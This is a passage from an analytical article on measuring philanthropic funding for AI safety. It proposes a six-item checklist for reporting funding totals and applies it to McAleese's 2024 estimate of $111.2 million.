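Multiplying the two changes avoids the problem because the order doesn't affect the result. Coefficient's giving grew by a factor of about 2.1, and the wider boundary raises the figure by a factor of about 3.1. Together they give the full 6.4-fold increase.

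The split between coverage and growth also depends on which year's giving is used for the five funders missing from McAleese's three-fund total. If they are added at their 2025 level, the whole $121 million counts as a change in coverage. If they are added at their 2024 level, at most $68.5 million counts as coverage and the rest as growth, assuming that Macroscopic gave the same amount in both years.

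### A checklist for a usable total

Most of this work would be unnecessary if every total came with six pieces of information:

- **Coverage:** the funders included, and any large ones left out. Manifund tracks more than 800 funders in Trace but has only 13 rows in its bulletin, so "all major funders" is too vague.
- **Year rule:** booking at award or spreading. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so this choice could greatly change its 2026 total.
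- **Data date:** the day someone read each source. An earlier version of the bulletin from Manifund gave Coefficient's 2025 total as $400 million from 226 grants, compared with $409 million from 232 grants in November.
- **Boundary:** a rule clear enough for someone else to select the same grants.
- **Overlaps removed:** which transfers between funders the total subtracts, and how much they come to.
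- **Extrapolated part:** the number of dollars that don't come from listed grants.

McAleese's $111.2 million for 2024 meets some of these requirements:

| Item | Does McAleese state it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, in nine rows | The table doesn't list omissions such as Longview and companies' safety teams |
| Year rule | No | The National Science Foundation's row is half of a two-year programme, while the Future of Life Institute's is based on programmes announced in 2024 |
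| Data date | Roughly, January 2025 | The day he read each database |
| Boundary | Partly | He defines AI safety but gives no rule for selecting grants |
| Overlaps removed | Partly | He subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, but doesn't explain how he treats its $5 million for the National Science Foundation's programme |
| Extrapolated part | Yes, $5 million for the Future of Life Institute | Any allowance for donors he didn't include |

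The most important difference is probably the date of the data, because the missing Survival and Flourishing Fund grants come to 12% of the total. The possible overlap with the National Science Foundation is smaller, at most $5 million, and matters only if Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure also includes its contribution.

Someone quoting the total could cover most of the checklist in one sentence: "Eight named funders and a few smaller sources gave about $111 million to AI safety in 2024, according to grant data read in January 2025, including an estimated $5 million from the Future of Life Institute but excluding Longview Philanthropy and AI companies' own safety teams."
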